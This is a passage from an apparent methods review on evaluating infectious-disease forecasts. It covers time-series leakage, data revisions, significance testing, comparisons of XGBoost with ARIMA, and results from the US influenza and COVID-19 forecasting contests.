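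Forecasters can check part of the condition. In *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman describe an R function that runs a Ljung–Box test, which looks for correlation between errors at different times. If the test finds any, the cross-validated error may be too low and the forecaster should not use it. Hewamalage and colleagues accept random cross-validation for short series if the errors show no such correlation, but stress that the proof covers only stationary series.

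In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) tested how much it matters to keep later data out of training. They used 11 methods to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of each of 62 real series, then compared the estimates with its actual error on the last 30%. Random cross-validation had the best average rank for the 31 stationary series but was among the worst methods for the 31 non-stationary ones, where holding out later periods did best. Across all the series, cross-validation tended to understate the error, while tests in time order tended to overstate it.

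Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in that comparison did not account for non-stationarity, although Cerqueira and colleagues did difference the series that had trends. A bigger concern for epidemic work is that the comparison used hourly or daily data with thousands of observations.

Epidemic forecasts usually don't meet the conditions. New variants, changes in testing and control measures make the series non-stationary. Adding weather columns means the model is no longer purely autoregressive. Forecasting several weeks ahead also produces correlated errors, even if the model is perfect. If each week brings one unpredictable shock with a lasting effect, a forecast four weeks ahead misses four shocks. The same forecast made a week later misses three of those shocks too, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.75. When a random split puts one of these rows in the test set and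 the other in the training set, the trees can fit shocks that should be unpredictable at the time of the forecast.

When the record is short, a reasonable compromise for tuning is to leave out one whole season at a time and train on the rest, including later seasons. This uses the data efficiently and keeps the test weeks' neighbours out of the training data. In the final comparison, every model should still be trained only on data from before the weeks it forecasts.

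### Gaps between training and test periods

A training row for horizon 3 is incomplete until four weeks after its last feature. If a forecaster builds the whole table in advance and keeps every row whose features end before 16 November, three training rows will contain outcomes from the future. Their features end on 26 October, 2 November and 9 November, but their outcomes come from the weeks ending 23 November to 7 December. Dropping these rows creates the only gap that a rolling-origin test needs. A longer gap would exclude recent weeks of data that a real forecaster would have had.

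Holding out a season from the middle of the record requires wider gaps, on both sides of the season. With eight weeks of lags and an outcome four weeks ahead, each row covers 12 weeks, so two rows must be at least 12 weeks apart to share no weekly values. That means removing 11 rows on each side of the season, or 22 of the 150 rows in a three-year record. Ray and colleagues got this separation with almost no extra loss of data, because Flusion did not train on the off-season, which lasts about 21 weeks. They compare the omission to "purging" and "embargoing", the names for such gaps in financial forecasting.

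### Data that changed later

A test that splits the data correctly by date can still leak future information if it uses figures that were corrected later. Suppose Wednesday's report shows 80 admissions for the latest week, hospitals later correct this to 100, and the final count for the following week is 110. The naive forecast, which repeats the latest figure, misses by 30 using the data available at the time but by only 10 using the corrected data. A seasonal naive forecast of 95 misses by 15 in both cases, so the corrected data make the naive forecast look like the better of the two when it was worse in real time.

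Delphi reran its linear emergency-visit model on corrected data for the 2024/25 season. The influenza forecasts scored about 20% better than those it made from the data available each week. They improved while admissions were rising or near their peak, but barely during the decline. For COVID-19, the scores did not differ significantly.

Twenty per cent is as large as many of the improvements that researchers report for new models. If boosted trees tested on final data beat a team's real-time forecast by 15%, the trees may well be the worse model. Comparing two models that both used final data is fairer, but the result can still favour whichever relies more on the newest count. In either case, the reported error is probably lower than the model's error would be in real-time use.

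This happened to a prominent study in 2026. Aygün and colleagues had reported in *Nature* that forecasting software written by Google's AI system ERA beat the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts, by 11% in WIS for 2024/25. The ensemble's forecasts came from real time, but ERA's used data with later corrections. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the newest data point later changed:

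| Later change in the newest value | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two scored about the same where the data barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 state-weeks accounted for a fifth of the total difference, and forecasts dated 28 December, when holidays disrupt reporting, accounted for 28% of it. Sorting by the absolute size of the correction gave a similar pattern. The system was good, and a revised version topped the leaderboards for real-time forecasts of three diseases the next season, but the test on past data could not have shown that it was good.

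Delphi's result for COVID-19 in the same season seems to conflict with this. One possible reason is that scores in Delphi's report varied so much, often by more than their average, that an 11% difference could go unnoticed. Another is that models differ in how much they depend on the newest value.

The proper solution is to rebuild each week's data from archived snapshots and score all forecasts against one later version. Ray and colleagues scored Flusion against the release of 1 May 2024, the last before reporting became voluntary. Flusion still came first when they excluded forecasts whose most recent data value was later revised by 10 or more admissions. Where no snapshots exist, a forecaster can at least test how much scores worsen when the last week or two of data is withheld from every model. Bracher and Funk criticize the many studies that only list their use of final data as a limitation,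 and they recommend testing in real time wherever possible.

### How little one test year proves

Many disease studies test on the last 12 months of a monthly series, which gives only 12 errors. These are rarely independent, because a model that is too low in March is usually too low in April. If the correlation between errors is 0.6 one month apart, 0.36 two months apart, and keeps shrinking by the same factor, the average of 12 errors is about as precise as the average of three or four independent ones.

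One change in level can then decide the whole comparison. In this invented year, an outbreak in September lifts cases above anything in the training data:

| Model | Error, January to August | Error, September to December | MAE for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5 | 40 | 16.7 |
| ARIMA | 8 | 20 | 12.0 |

ARIMA beat XGBoost by 28% over the full twelve months, although XGBoost was better in eight of them. If the data had ended in August, XGBoost would have won by 38%.

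The usual way to ask whether such a difference could be chance is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each of $P$ forecasts, it takes the difference $d_t$ between the two models' losses, such as their absolute errors, and compares the average with its uncertainty:

$$DM = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ is their covariance with the differences $j$ steps earlier. The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of good $h$-step-ahead forecasts share unforeseen shocks only when the forecasts are less than $h$ steps apart. In a long record, a test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

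In short records the test finds differences too often. A standard correction, which Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, describe along with its rivals, multiplies the result by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and uses a stricter threshold. With 12 forecasts one month ahead, the factor is 0.96 and the threshold about 2.20. At four months ahead the factor falls to 0.71. In the invented year, the corrected statistic is 1.43 in ARIMA's favour, well short of significant.

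Even that is too generous, because at one month ahead the formula assumes no correlation between months, and the invented errors come in two long runs. Fixed-smoothing versions of the test include more of the correlation and use a higher threshold because a short record gives a poor estimate of it. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, found that these versions keep false alarms near the stated rate even with few observations. A version that includes correlations up to two months apart lowers the statistic for the invented year to 1.0 and raises the threshold to 2.7.

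The choice of version can change a published conclusion. Shin and Schor compared 40 quarterly forecasts of US economic growth with a no-change forecast. The difference was significant under three standard versions of the test but not under four alternatives designed for short records. They advise trusting the alternatives. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that very strong correlation first makes real differences harder to detect with the original test and, beyond a certain point, produces false ones. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, applies the small-sample correction even with 204 to 208 observations, a number it considers modest.

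In *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023) applied fixed-smoothing tests to eight teams' forecasts of US deaths over 40 weeks. Errors became more variable halfway through, so they analysed the two 20-week halves separately. The benchmark was a simple curve through the last five observations. No team beat it one week ahead, and it was often significantly more accurate. At three and four weeks, some teams did beat it significantly, mostly in the first half. The combined forecasts also beat it at these horizons in the second half, but not significantly.

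Adding places does not solve the problem, because the states share the same winter. With 50 states and 26 forecast dates, it is safer to average the differences across states for each date and test the 26 averages than to test all 1,300 differences. A forecaster who compares ten variants with a baseline also needs a stricter significance threshold, since ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

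A significant result still applies only to the period tested. A significant result from one winter shows that the gap between two models was larger than the week-to-week noise, but not how much the gap varies between winters. To measure that, the forecaster needs several test seasons and should report each season's score separately.

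## Studies that compare XGBoost with ARIMA and simpler forecasts

Most published comparisons of XGBoost with ARIMA test both models on a single period at the end of the data, often just 12 months. XGBoost wins more often than it loses, but some of the wins occur because one model gets the overall level wrong, and others because the competing model had less information or was easy to beat.

### Haemorrhagic fever and brucellosis in China

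Lv and colleagues forecast mainland China's monthly cases of haemorrhagic fever with renal syndrome, which people catch from rodents. They trained XGBoost and SARIMA on the 168 months from 2004 to 2017 and tested them on 2018. XGBoost's inputs, lagged counts and a yes-or-no column for each month, were equivalent to SARIMA's past counts and seasonal term.

They made one-month forecasts from real counts and recursive forecasts for the whole year. In the table below, the mean error is reported cases minus forecast cases, so a negative value means the forecasts were too high on average. The last column shows the RMSE after subtracting the mean error from each error, $\sqrt{\text{RMSE}^2 - \text{mean error}^2}$.

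| Forecasts for 2018 | MAE | RMSE | Mean error | RMSE without the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA, one month | 185 | 249 | −61 | 242 |
| XGBoost, one month | 132 | 179 | +34 | 175 |
| SARIMA, whole year | 260 | 303 | −260 | 155 |
| XGBoost, whole year | 173 | 223 | +98 | 201 |

XGBoost's MAE was 33% lower than SARIMA's over the whole year, and Lv and colleagues stress this result because a health department needs forecasts several months ahead. But the advantage comes from SARIMA forecasting too many cases in every month of a single year, 2018. Its mean error is exactly as large as its MAE, which can happen only if all its errors were in the same direction. Apart from that consistent overestimate, SARIMA followed the year's ups and downs more closely than XGBoost did, with a remaining error of 155 cases against 201.

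The one-month result is better evidence for XGBoost, though it covers only 12 months. XGBoost's MAE was 29% lower, and removing the mean errors hardly changes the gap.

SARIMA fitted the training data slightly better than XGBoost, with an MAE of 108 cases against 113, so XGBoost shows no sign of the overfitting seen in the Bangladesh COVID-19 study. The XGBoost trees had only two levels. Lv and colleagues chose the settings by tenfold cross-validation on the training years, and the six best combinations had errors within 1% of each other. The cross-validated RMSE was 238 cases, well above the 179 in the one-month test, probably because the disease was more common in the early years.

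The study compares its models with a naive forecast only through Theil's U, which measures each model against a forecast that repeats last month's count. A value below 1 means the model did better, and all four values lie between 0.27 and 0.44. That forecast is easy to beat for a disease with two peaks a year, because last month's count is often far from this month's. Last year's count for the same month would be a harder test, and anyone could run it because the monthly data are public.

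XGBoost beat ARIMA by a larger margin in a 2020 study of human brucellosis, an infection from livestock. The researchers, one of whom also worked on the haemorrhagic fever study, trained both models on 126 months of national data, from January 2008 to June 2018, and tested them on the next 12 months. Both models again used only past counts and the season.

| Brucellosis cases per month | SARIMA | XGBoost |
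|---|---|---|
| MAE, training | 339 | 189 |
| MAE, test | 529 | 249 |
| RMSE, test | 586 | 281 |
| MAPE, test | 17.7% | 7.6% |

XGBoost's error rose by about a third from training to test, while SARIMA's rose by more than half, so overfitting does not seem to have been a problem here either. This is surprising, because the model came from the same forecastxgb package as the one in the Bangladesh COVID-19 study and also had no adjustment for trend. In that study, the forecasts kept returning to the level of an earlier wave. Brucellosis peaks every June or July, and its growth had eased after 2014, so the test year probably resembled the training years, which suits a model that predicts levels.

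The study had no naive baseline, and without the mean errors, readers cannot check whether SARIMA again had the level wrong. The tuning is also a concern, because the researchers adjusted XGBoost's settings repeatedly and kept the best-performing version without stating whether they judged it on the training or the test months. They chose the SARIMA model with a single automatic search on the training data.

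### An implausibly good dengue forecast

It is hard to believe the even larger win reported for XGBoost in Bangladesh. *Data‐Driven Machine Learning–Based Forecasting of Dengue in Bangladesh* used 288 months of national dengue cases, from 2000 to 2023, and tested the forecasts on the last 29 months, from August 2021. SARIMA and XGBoost both used past cases and the season. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 0.7 means a forecast about twice or half the true count.

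| Error in log cases | SARIMA, training | SARIMA, test | XGBoost, training | XGBoost, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.79 | 2.12 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| RMSE | 1.19 | 2.52 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| MASE | 0.57 | 1.53 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

In the test period, SARIMA was typically wrong by a factor of eight and XGBoost by a factor of 1.7. But XGBoost had been wrong by a factor of three on its training data, even though the test months should have been harder to forecast. There were 321,179 cases in 2023, compared with 101,324 in 2019, the worst year before the test began, and nothing in the counts up to July 2021 suggested an outbreak of that size.

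Part of the drop in error may come from the logarithm. The log scale magnifies small differences between months with few or no cases, which were common in the training period and absent from the test period. But SARIMA's error more than doubled over the same months. The article does not explain this gap. XGBoost may have received each month's real count before forecasting the next, while SARIMA forecast all 29 months from July 2021. Information from the test period may also have leaked into the XGBoost model in some other way.

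The low test error also sets the width of the 95% intervals around the study's forecasts for 2024 to 2028. Each interval runs from the forecast divided by 3.4 to the forecast multiplied by 3.4, and the factor is the same for all five years. If the intervals were based on XGBoost's training error instead, the factor would be 20.

### When the models have different inputs

In the three comparisons above, both models used essentially the same information. In two others, XGBoost had much more or much less information than a rival model, so the results are weak evidence about the trees themselves.

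XGBoost had the advantage in *A Comparison of Infectious Disease Forecasting Methods across Locations, Diseases, and Time* (Dixon, Keshavamurthy and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The researchers forecast monthly cases of campylobacteriosis (a common food-borne infection), typhoid and Q-fever (which spreads from livestock). They trained the machine-learning models on regional data from seven countries, covering 2009 to 2017 where available. They tested the forecasts for January to August 2018 in 65 regions of Australia, Israel and the United States.

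Dixon and colleagues compared XGBoost with GLARMA, a statistical model related to ARIMA but designed for counts. They rejected ARIMA itself because the counts were far from normally distributed and ARIMA performed poorly with many inputs. They also tested random forests and two neural networks. XGBoost without region names among its inputs had the lowest overall error for all three diseases, by MAE, RMSE and a measure based on the Poisson distribution.

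XGBoost had 46 inputs, including climate, population, sanitation and child mortality, and was trained on all the countries together. Dixon and colleagues write that all models had the same inputs, but they also call GLARMA "univariate" and explain that it could take only a few extra variables, each added by hand. They also appear to have fitted GLARMA separately for each region. XGBoost's lead could therefore come from the trees, the extra inputs or the pooled training.

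Past case counts were the most important input overall. The extra inputs probably helped mainly by describing the regions. Elevation never changes, the population figures came out every five years, and many of the others were annual. Inputs that change so slowly cannot predict a rise in cases next month, but they can help the model distinguish a large city from a remote district. This would explain why the model did well without region names.

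The tree models may also have had newer data than GLARMA. For each month, they averaged 12 forecasts, made from data one to 12 months old. Read literally, this means the August forecast used data up to July, although the study classes August as a long-term forecast, eight months after the end of training. GLARMA may have had to forecast all eight months from December.

XGBoost's lead was also uneven. The overall score averages over regions within each country and then over the three countries, so Australia's eight regions count as much as America's 51. The Australian regions also had more than four times as many campylobacteriosis cases each as the American ones, so the overall result for that disease mostly reflects Australia. In the United States, GLARMA and XGBoost were about equally good. GLARMA was the best model for typhoid in the 20 regions with the most cases. In Israel, where a region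 averaged 0.06 typhoid cases a month, all the models tied. Forecasting zero every month would have been about as good, but the study didn't include a naive baseline that would have shown this.

XGBoost was at a disadvantage in *Integrating distributed lag non-linear models and deep learning reveals meteorological drivers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study forecast influenza positivity, the share of tests that are positive, in Putian, a subtropical city in south-eastern China. Positivity depends less than case counts on how many people get tested. The proposed model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains some information from earlier steps. The baselines were XGBoost and an ARIMA model with outside inputs. All three models were trained on data from 2018 to 2022 and forecast 2023, when influenza returned strongly after the pandemic restrictions.

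| Error in percentage points of positivity | LSTM | ARIMA | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A, MAE | 0.9 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Influenza A, RMSE | 3.5 | 23.8 | 21.6 |
| Influenza B, MAE | 0.2 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Influenza B, RMSE | 1.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the LSTM forecast best because it has memory, since a linear model and a nonlinear one without memory both failed. But the LSTM received the previous 15 days of data, including past positivity, while XGBoost received only the current values of the weather, testing volume, mask rules and a few other variables. They withheld lags deliberately, to isolate the effect of the LSTM's design, but by their own analysis past positivity was by far the LSTM's most important input. The experiment therefore shows that a model without recent positivity forecasts badly, as XGBoost did when it had only the weather to predict malaria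 in Goa. Adding two or three lags to XGBoost's inputs would have tested the claim about memory.

ARIMA can use past values, but it apparently forecast all of 2023 from the end of 2022. The influence of the last observations fades over such a long period, so ARIMA's forecasts would depend mostly on the same outside variables as XGBoost's. This may be why the two models had almost the same MAE for influenza A. For influenza B, ARIMA's MAE was 30% lower than XGBoost's.

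The LSTM's errors are suspiciously small. The hospitals tested about nine patients a day on average, so one extra positive result moves the daily positivity rate by about 11 percentage points. Even a perfect model would miss by more than 0.9 points on average in a year with two waves of influenza A. The study also describes the LSTM's forecasts as daily but the baselines' as weekly, so the errors may not be comparable. It did not test the obvious naive forecast, which repeats the latest positivity rate.

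### A 78% improvement on a weak baseline

In *Forecasting influenza incidence as an ordinal variable using machine learning*, Wang, Kwok and Riley (2023) make the largest claim among the studies with an explicit naive baseline. They forecast levels of influenza-like illness instead of counts. For each of 32 countries, mostly in Europe, they divided the range from zero to just above the highest weekly count into ten equal levels. XGBoost's inputs were the month, the season and the two most recent levels available at the time of the forecast. They trained the models on five years of data and forecast the following year, using 2015, 2016 and 2017 as test years.

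One study compared XGBoost with two simpler forecasts. The null model repeated the latest level, and the other used the most common level for the same week in other years. XGBoost, refitted every week, had an error 78% lower than the null model's one week ahead and 62% lower four weeks ahead. The study did not test ARIMA or any other linear model.

The choice of score explains much of the 78%. More than 60% of all weeks were at level 1, and fewer than 1% were at levels 9 and 10. Wang and colleagues wanted the rare high levels to matter, so they averaged the error within each level and then averaged across levels. As a result, a single peak week can count as much as all the quiet weeks of a year combined.

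To see how this affects the null model, suppose a year has 44 weeks at level 1 and a wave that passes through levels 2, 4, 7, 9, 8, 5, 3 and 2 in the other eight. The null model's forecasts are always one week late.

| One-week forecast | Ordinary MAE | Error averaged by level |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest level | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| Latest level plus its last change | 0.19 | 1.13 |

The null model is wrong by a third of a level in an average week, but its score is 1.75 because the errors are averaged by level. Adding the last change to its forecasts, while keeping them between 1 and 10, cuts the score by 36%. This rule needs no training and uses the same two levels that XGBoost used. An autoregression might do even better, so the 78% mostly shows how poor a flat forecast is during a wave. Wang and colleagues note that their results are not directly comparable with those of other forecasting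 studies.

The four-week result also relied on future data. To forecast week 20 from week 16, the refitted model trained on outcomes up to week 19, three weeks after the forecast was supposed to be made. The version fitted once a year did not have this advantage, and its errors were higher, particularly three and four weeks ahead. The levels also depend on each country's highest count over the whole period, including the test years, which is a milder form of leakage.

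XGBoost was least accurate where a warning would be most useful. Its forecasts were usually too low when influenza rose suddenly and too high when influenza fell. Its perfect scores came from Moldova, where 97.5% of weeks were at level 1.

### Results that favour ARIMA

ARIMA did better than XGBoost in a test on short series from outside epidemiology. *A Comparison of ARIMA and XGBoost Models for Time Series Analysis* (Egan and Fox, 2025) used data from two laboratory experiments in which people did several tasks at once, such as tracking a target while answering radio messages. One experiment had 24 participants, who worked for six minutes under each condition, and the other had 16. Egan and Fox forecast how well each person coped with the combined load over time. They differenced each series until it was stationary, then trained the models on 70% of it and tested them on the other 30%.

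ARIMA had lower errors than XGBoost in almost all conditions of the first experiment and most conditions of the second, although Egan and Fox had expected XGBoost to capture patterns that ARIMA could not. However, ARIMA was tested on the last 30% of each series and XGBoost on a random 30%. Egan and Fox warn that this makes a direct comparison misleading, since the end of a series may happen to be easier to predict.

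The random split more likely helped XGBoost. In the first experiment, the performance measure was a smoothed estimate, so leakage between neighbouring values was especially likely. XGBoost explained at least 97% of the variance in all but one condition of that experiment, which would be remarkable for a real forecast. ARIMA still mostly outperformed XGBoost. Both models had percentage errors above 50% in every condition, probably because differencing leaves many values close to zero.

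The rolling-origin test on dengue in Rio de Janeiro gives stronger evidence for ARIMA because it compared ARIMA and XGBoost from more starting dates than any other disease comparison in this section. When both models used only case counts, ARIMA beat XGBoost at every forecast horizon, though its lead shrank from 24% one week ahead to 11% at 12 weeks. Still, a tuned XGBoost model might have closed the gap.

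In Hong Kong, the type of model affected forecast accuracy less than the method of combining models. *An adaptive weight ensemble approach to forecast influenza activity* tested statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning models there, where influenza has no regular season. Individual models reduced WIS by 25% to 31%, while an average whose weights adapted over time reduced it by 46%.

### Who won, and under which conditions

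The next table sets out the conditions of the seven main comparisons.

| Data | Test period | Were the inputs the same? | Naive baseline | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhagic fever, China | 12 months | Yes | Only within MASE and Theil's U | XGBoost |
| Brucellosis, China | 12 months | Yes | None | XGBoost |
| Dengue, Bangladesh | 29 months | Yes, as described | Only within MASE | XGBoost, but its test error is implausible |
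| Three diseases in three countries | 8 months | Probably not, XGBoost had more | None | XGBoost overall, GLARMA for typhoid where it was most common |
| Influenza positivity, Putian | 12 months | XGBoost had no past positivity | None | ARIMA for influenza B, nearly equal for A |
| Influenza-like illness, 32 countries | 3 years | No linear rival | Latest level and usual level for the week | XGBoost |
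| Multitasking performance | 30% of each series | Different test points | Only within MASE | ARIMA in most conditions |

XGBoost's most credible wins are in the two studies from China. Both diseases have a strong, regular season. Both series covered the whole country, so the monthly counts had little random noise, and both provided more than ten years of training data. These conditions suit trees, but they also suit a seasonal naive forecast, which neither study tested.

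### Publication bias and untuned rivals

The published record probably makes XGBoost look better than it is. Several of these papers cite the lack of earlier XGBoost work on the disease as a reason for the study. Such a paper is easier to write, and probably easier to publish, if the new method performs best. In *Prediction of influenza outbreaks in Fuzhou, China*, XGBoost outperformed SARIMA and two other standard methods, as it usually does in these studies. In the Putian study, the new method was a neural network, and it outperformed XGBoost.

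Selective publication alone can make XGBoost look much more accurate than SARIMA. Suppose the two models are equally accurate in the long run, but the logarithm of the ratio between their errors varies from one test year to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3. If researchers publish only when XGBoost wins, its published errors will typically be about 21% lower than SARIMA's. In about one test year in eleven, XGBoost's errors would be at least 33% lower by chance, a win as large as the one for haemorrhagic fever.

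The ratio of XGBoost's error to ARIMA's can vary even more on real data. Across the seven test windows for COVID-19 cases in Bangladesh, XGBoost's error ranged from 11% below ARIMA's to four times ARIMA's.

Unfavourable results do get published, as the Bangladesh COVID-19 study and Egan and Fox's experiment show, but nobody can tell from the published articles how many others went unpublished. The articles are also not fully independent of each other, because the two from China share an author, as do the two from Bangladesh, and authors tend to reuse the same software and methods.

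Weak comparison models are easier to detect than missing studies. Researchers often spend more effort on the method they propose than on the models they compare it with, as the repeated adjustments to XGBoost in the brucellosis study suggest. An automatic search for the best ARIMA model is reasonable, but it can hide how uncertain the choice is. For haemorrhagic fever, the selected SARIMA model beat the second by only 0.2 on the selection criterion, which is practically a tie. The second model might have forecast a different level for 2018, and the level decided the year-long comparison, but Lv and colleagues reported test errors only for the selected model.

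Some comparisons put XGBoost at a disadvantage. The Bangladesh dengue study used default tree settings, the Rio study used far too many trees, and the Putian study used no lags. A loss under these conditions is weak evidence about boosted trees in general, as is a win over a badly chosen ARIMA model.

None of the seven studies in the table reports comparing XGBoost with a linear regression on the same features. This comparison would best isolate the value of the trees, because both models would have the same lags, seasonal columns and training rows, and only the trees' ability to learn nonlinear patterns would differ. Adding the regression takes a few extra lines of code, as does adding a seasonal naive forecast.

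## Results in real-time forecasting contests

Forecasting contests avoid most of the weaknesses of published comparisons because teams must submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A team can't tune its model on the test season, train it on data that were corrected later, or decide afterwards not to publish a poor result. The organisers choose the baseline and the scoring method, and each rival model comes from a team that wants it to win. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the main American contest for that disease, also time-stamps every submission, which is why Cramer, Huang and Wang (2022) call it a "public, independent registration system" for forecasts.

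However, contests compare entries rather than methods, and an entry can change during the season. Shemetov and Weber list three changes to Delphi's influenza entry between November 2024 and January 2025. It began as an average of past seasons and a straight-line extrapolation, and it included an autoregression only from 11 December. For COVID-19, Delphi found that the linear emergency-visit model it used by the end of the season would have beaten the hub's combined forecast if Delphi had used it from the start. The forecasts Delphi submitted scored much worse, largely because the first few weeks were poor. But the rerun was a test on past data, and Delphi ran it after seeing which inputs had worked.

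### How the contests work

The COVID-19 hub uses the same format as FluSight, with weekly hospital admissions, four horizons and 23 quantiles. It covers 53 places (the states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the nation), so a full submission contains 53 × 4 × 23 = 4,876 numbers each week. NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a session from a training course, reports over 9,000 submissions from 130 models between April 2020 and summer 2024. The University of Massachusetts Amherst group that built Flusion ran the hub during those years, and the CDC took over when the hub reopened in late 2024.

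The organisers also combine the entries into one forecast, usually by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile. If five teams give 110, 120, 130, 150 and 400 as their 90% quantiles, the combined value is 130, and the 400 has no more influence than the 150. The CDC uses the combined forecast in its public statements. In CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025), 34 forecasts from 29 groups produced a range of 7,300 to 33,000 national admissions for the week ending 22 March.

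Raw average scores can be misleading when teams skip weeks. NFIDD scored the COVID-19 forecasts filed from November 2024 to early July 2025. Google's entry, Google_SAI-Ensemble, had an average WIS of 25.7, apparently far better than the combined forecast's 41.2. But Google filed in only 12 of the 33 weeks, probably when admissions were low. After adjustment for which forecasts each team filed, its score was about 6% worse than the flat baseline's. This figure is also uncertain, because the adjustment works reasonably well only if every pair of models shares at least about half of the forecasts.

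Teams skip weeks because the person who runs the model is ill, the data are late, or they don't like the forecast. Skipping for the last reason lets a team avoid some of its worst scores, so evaluations usually exclude models with too few submissions. The CDC required 75% of possible forecasts in 2023–24, and NFIDD's stricter comparison required 60%.

### Influenza from 2021 to 2024

FluSight first used hospital admissions as its target in the 2021–22 season. Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, scored 23 models for that season, including the combined forecast and the flat baseline, which repeats the last value. Only the combined forecast and five of the 21 team models beat the baseline. The next season, 12 of 18 models beat it. The table shows relative WIS for some of the models entered in both seasons.

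| Entry | Method | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | Linear autoregression | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Combined forecast | Median of the entries | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| PSI-DICE | Mechanistic | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Flat baseline | Last value repeated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | Mechanistic | 1.02 | 0.61 |

MOBS-GLEAM is a mechanistic model, which simulates how infections pass from person to person, in this case within many local populations linked by travel. It did slightly worse than the flat baseline in the first season but best of all the models in the second. Delphi's entry, CMU-TimeSeries, ranked first in the first season and second in the next. Mathis and colleagues call it a basic quantile autoregression, which is a linear model fitted to each quantile. Neither season had an entry labelled as boosted trees. The most similar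 entry was the random forest, which beat the baseline in both seasons but did worse than the linear model.

In 2021–22 influenza came in two waves, the second lasting into June, and hospitals did not have to report admissions until 2 February 2022. In 2022–23 national admissions rose steeply to 26,600 a week in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. A flat forecast does badly when admissions change that quickly, which may be why twice as many models beat it in 2022–23 as in 2021–22. The combined forecast was also poor during the steep rise. In its worst week, only 15% of its 95% intervals for four weeks ahead contained the outcome.

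In Ray and colleagues' evaluation of the 2023–24 season, Flusion came first with a relative weighted interval score (WIS) of 0.610, 17% below the combined forecast's 0.731. Flusion averages boosted trees with a linear autoregression, but its main boosted model did nearly as well alone when the team reran the season. That model did well mostly because of the older influenza data.

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* also ranked Flusion first among 28 models, but it computed WIS on the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. On this scale, forecasting 50 admissions when 100 occur receives about the same penalty as forecasting 500 when 1,000 occur, so large states no longer dominate the average. Flusion's win therefore did not depend on a few large states.

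No other model beat the combined forecast. That includes Stevens-GBR, the season's other boosted entry, so using boosted trees was not enough to do well. The flat baseline beat nine of the submitted models.

Flusion's most visible errors came after the first peak. Many northern states had one peak around Christmas and another in late February or early March. Ray and colleagues show that in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the forecasts made for 3 February predicted a continued decline when a second rise was coming. The combined forecast was wrong in the same way. If few earlier winters had a second peak, the trees would have learned to predict a decline, but nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

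### The 2024–25 influenza season

The next season was the worst in 15 years, according to Shemetov and Weber, and CDC's *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season* classified it as high severity. Flusion did not repeat its win. On the contest's public dashboard, Delphi reports, a mechanistic model called PSI-PROF had the lowest average WIS:

| Entry | Average WIS | MAE |
|---|---|---|
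| PSI-PROF | 128.6 | (not the lowest) |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 139.7 | 197.8 |
| Combined forecast | 140.8 | 196.6 |
| CEPH-Rtrend | (not the lowest) | 187.4 |

PSI-PROF did best on WIS, which scores the whole range of quantiles, with a value 9% lower than the combined forecast's. CEPH-Rtrend, a model that estimates how many people each case infects, did best on MAE, which here scores only the median.

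Delphi's own calculation gives PSI-PROF a WIS of 113, compared with 128.6 on the dashboard. By Delphi's count, the dashboard scored 4,160 forecasts per model, while Delphi scored 3,692. Delphi suspects that the dashboard included estimates for weeks that had already ended. PSI-PROF led in both calculations, but an average from one can't be compared with an average from the other.

PSI-PROF comes from Predictive Science, a company in San Diego. It divides each state's population into people who can catch influenza, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or gone to hospital. In a basic model of this kind, the number of new infections per day is

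$$\frac{R_0(t)}{D} \times \frac{S}{N} \times I$$

where $I$ is the number of infectious people, $D$ is how many days they stay infectious, and $S/N$ is the share of the population still susceptible. $R_0(t)$ is the number of people that one case would infect if everyone were susceptible, and PSI-PROF lets it change over time. Suppose it is 1.5 and 80% of people are susceptible. Each case then infects 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 others, and the wave grows. Once fewer than two thirds are susceptible, each case infects fewer than one other person, and the wave shrinks.

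The company fits the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that produces many sets of parameters and favours those that match the data. The team simulates the coming weeks with each set and takes its quantiles from the resulting range of forecasts. It then combines the state forecasts into a national one, allowing for the correlation between their errors.

A simple statistical model replaces the simulation in states with few admissions. The team also switches to a statistical model when it considers the future trend very uncertain, so PSI-PROF's score partly reflects human judgement.

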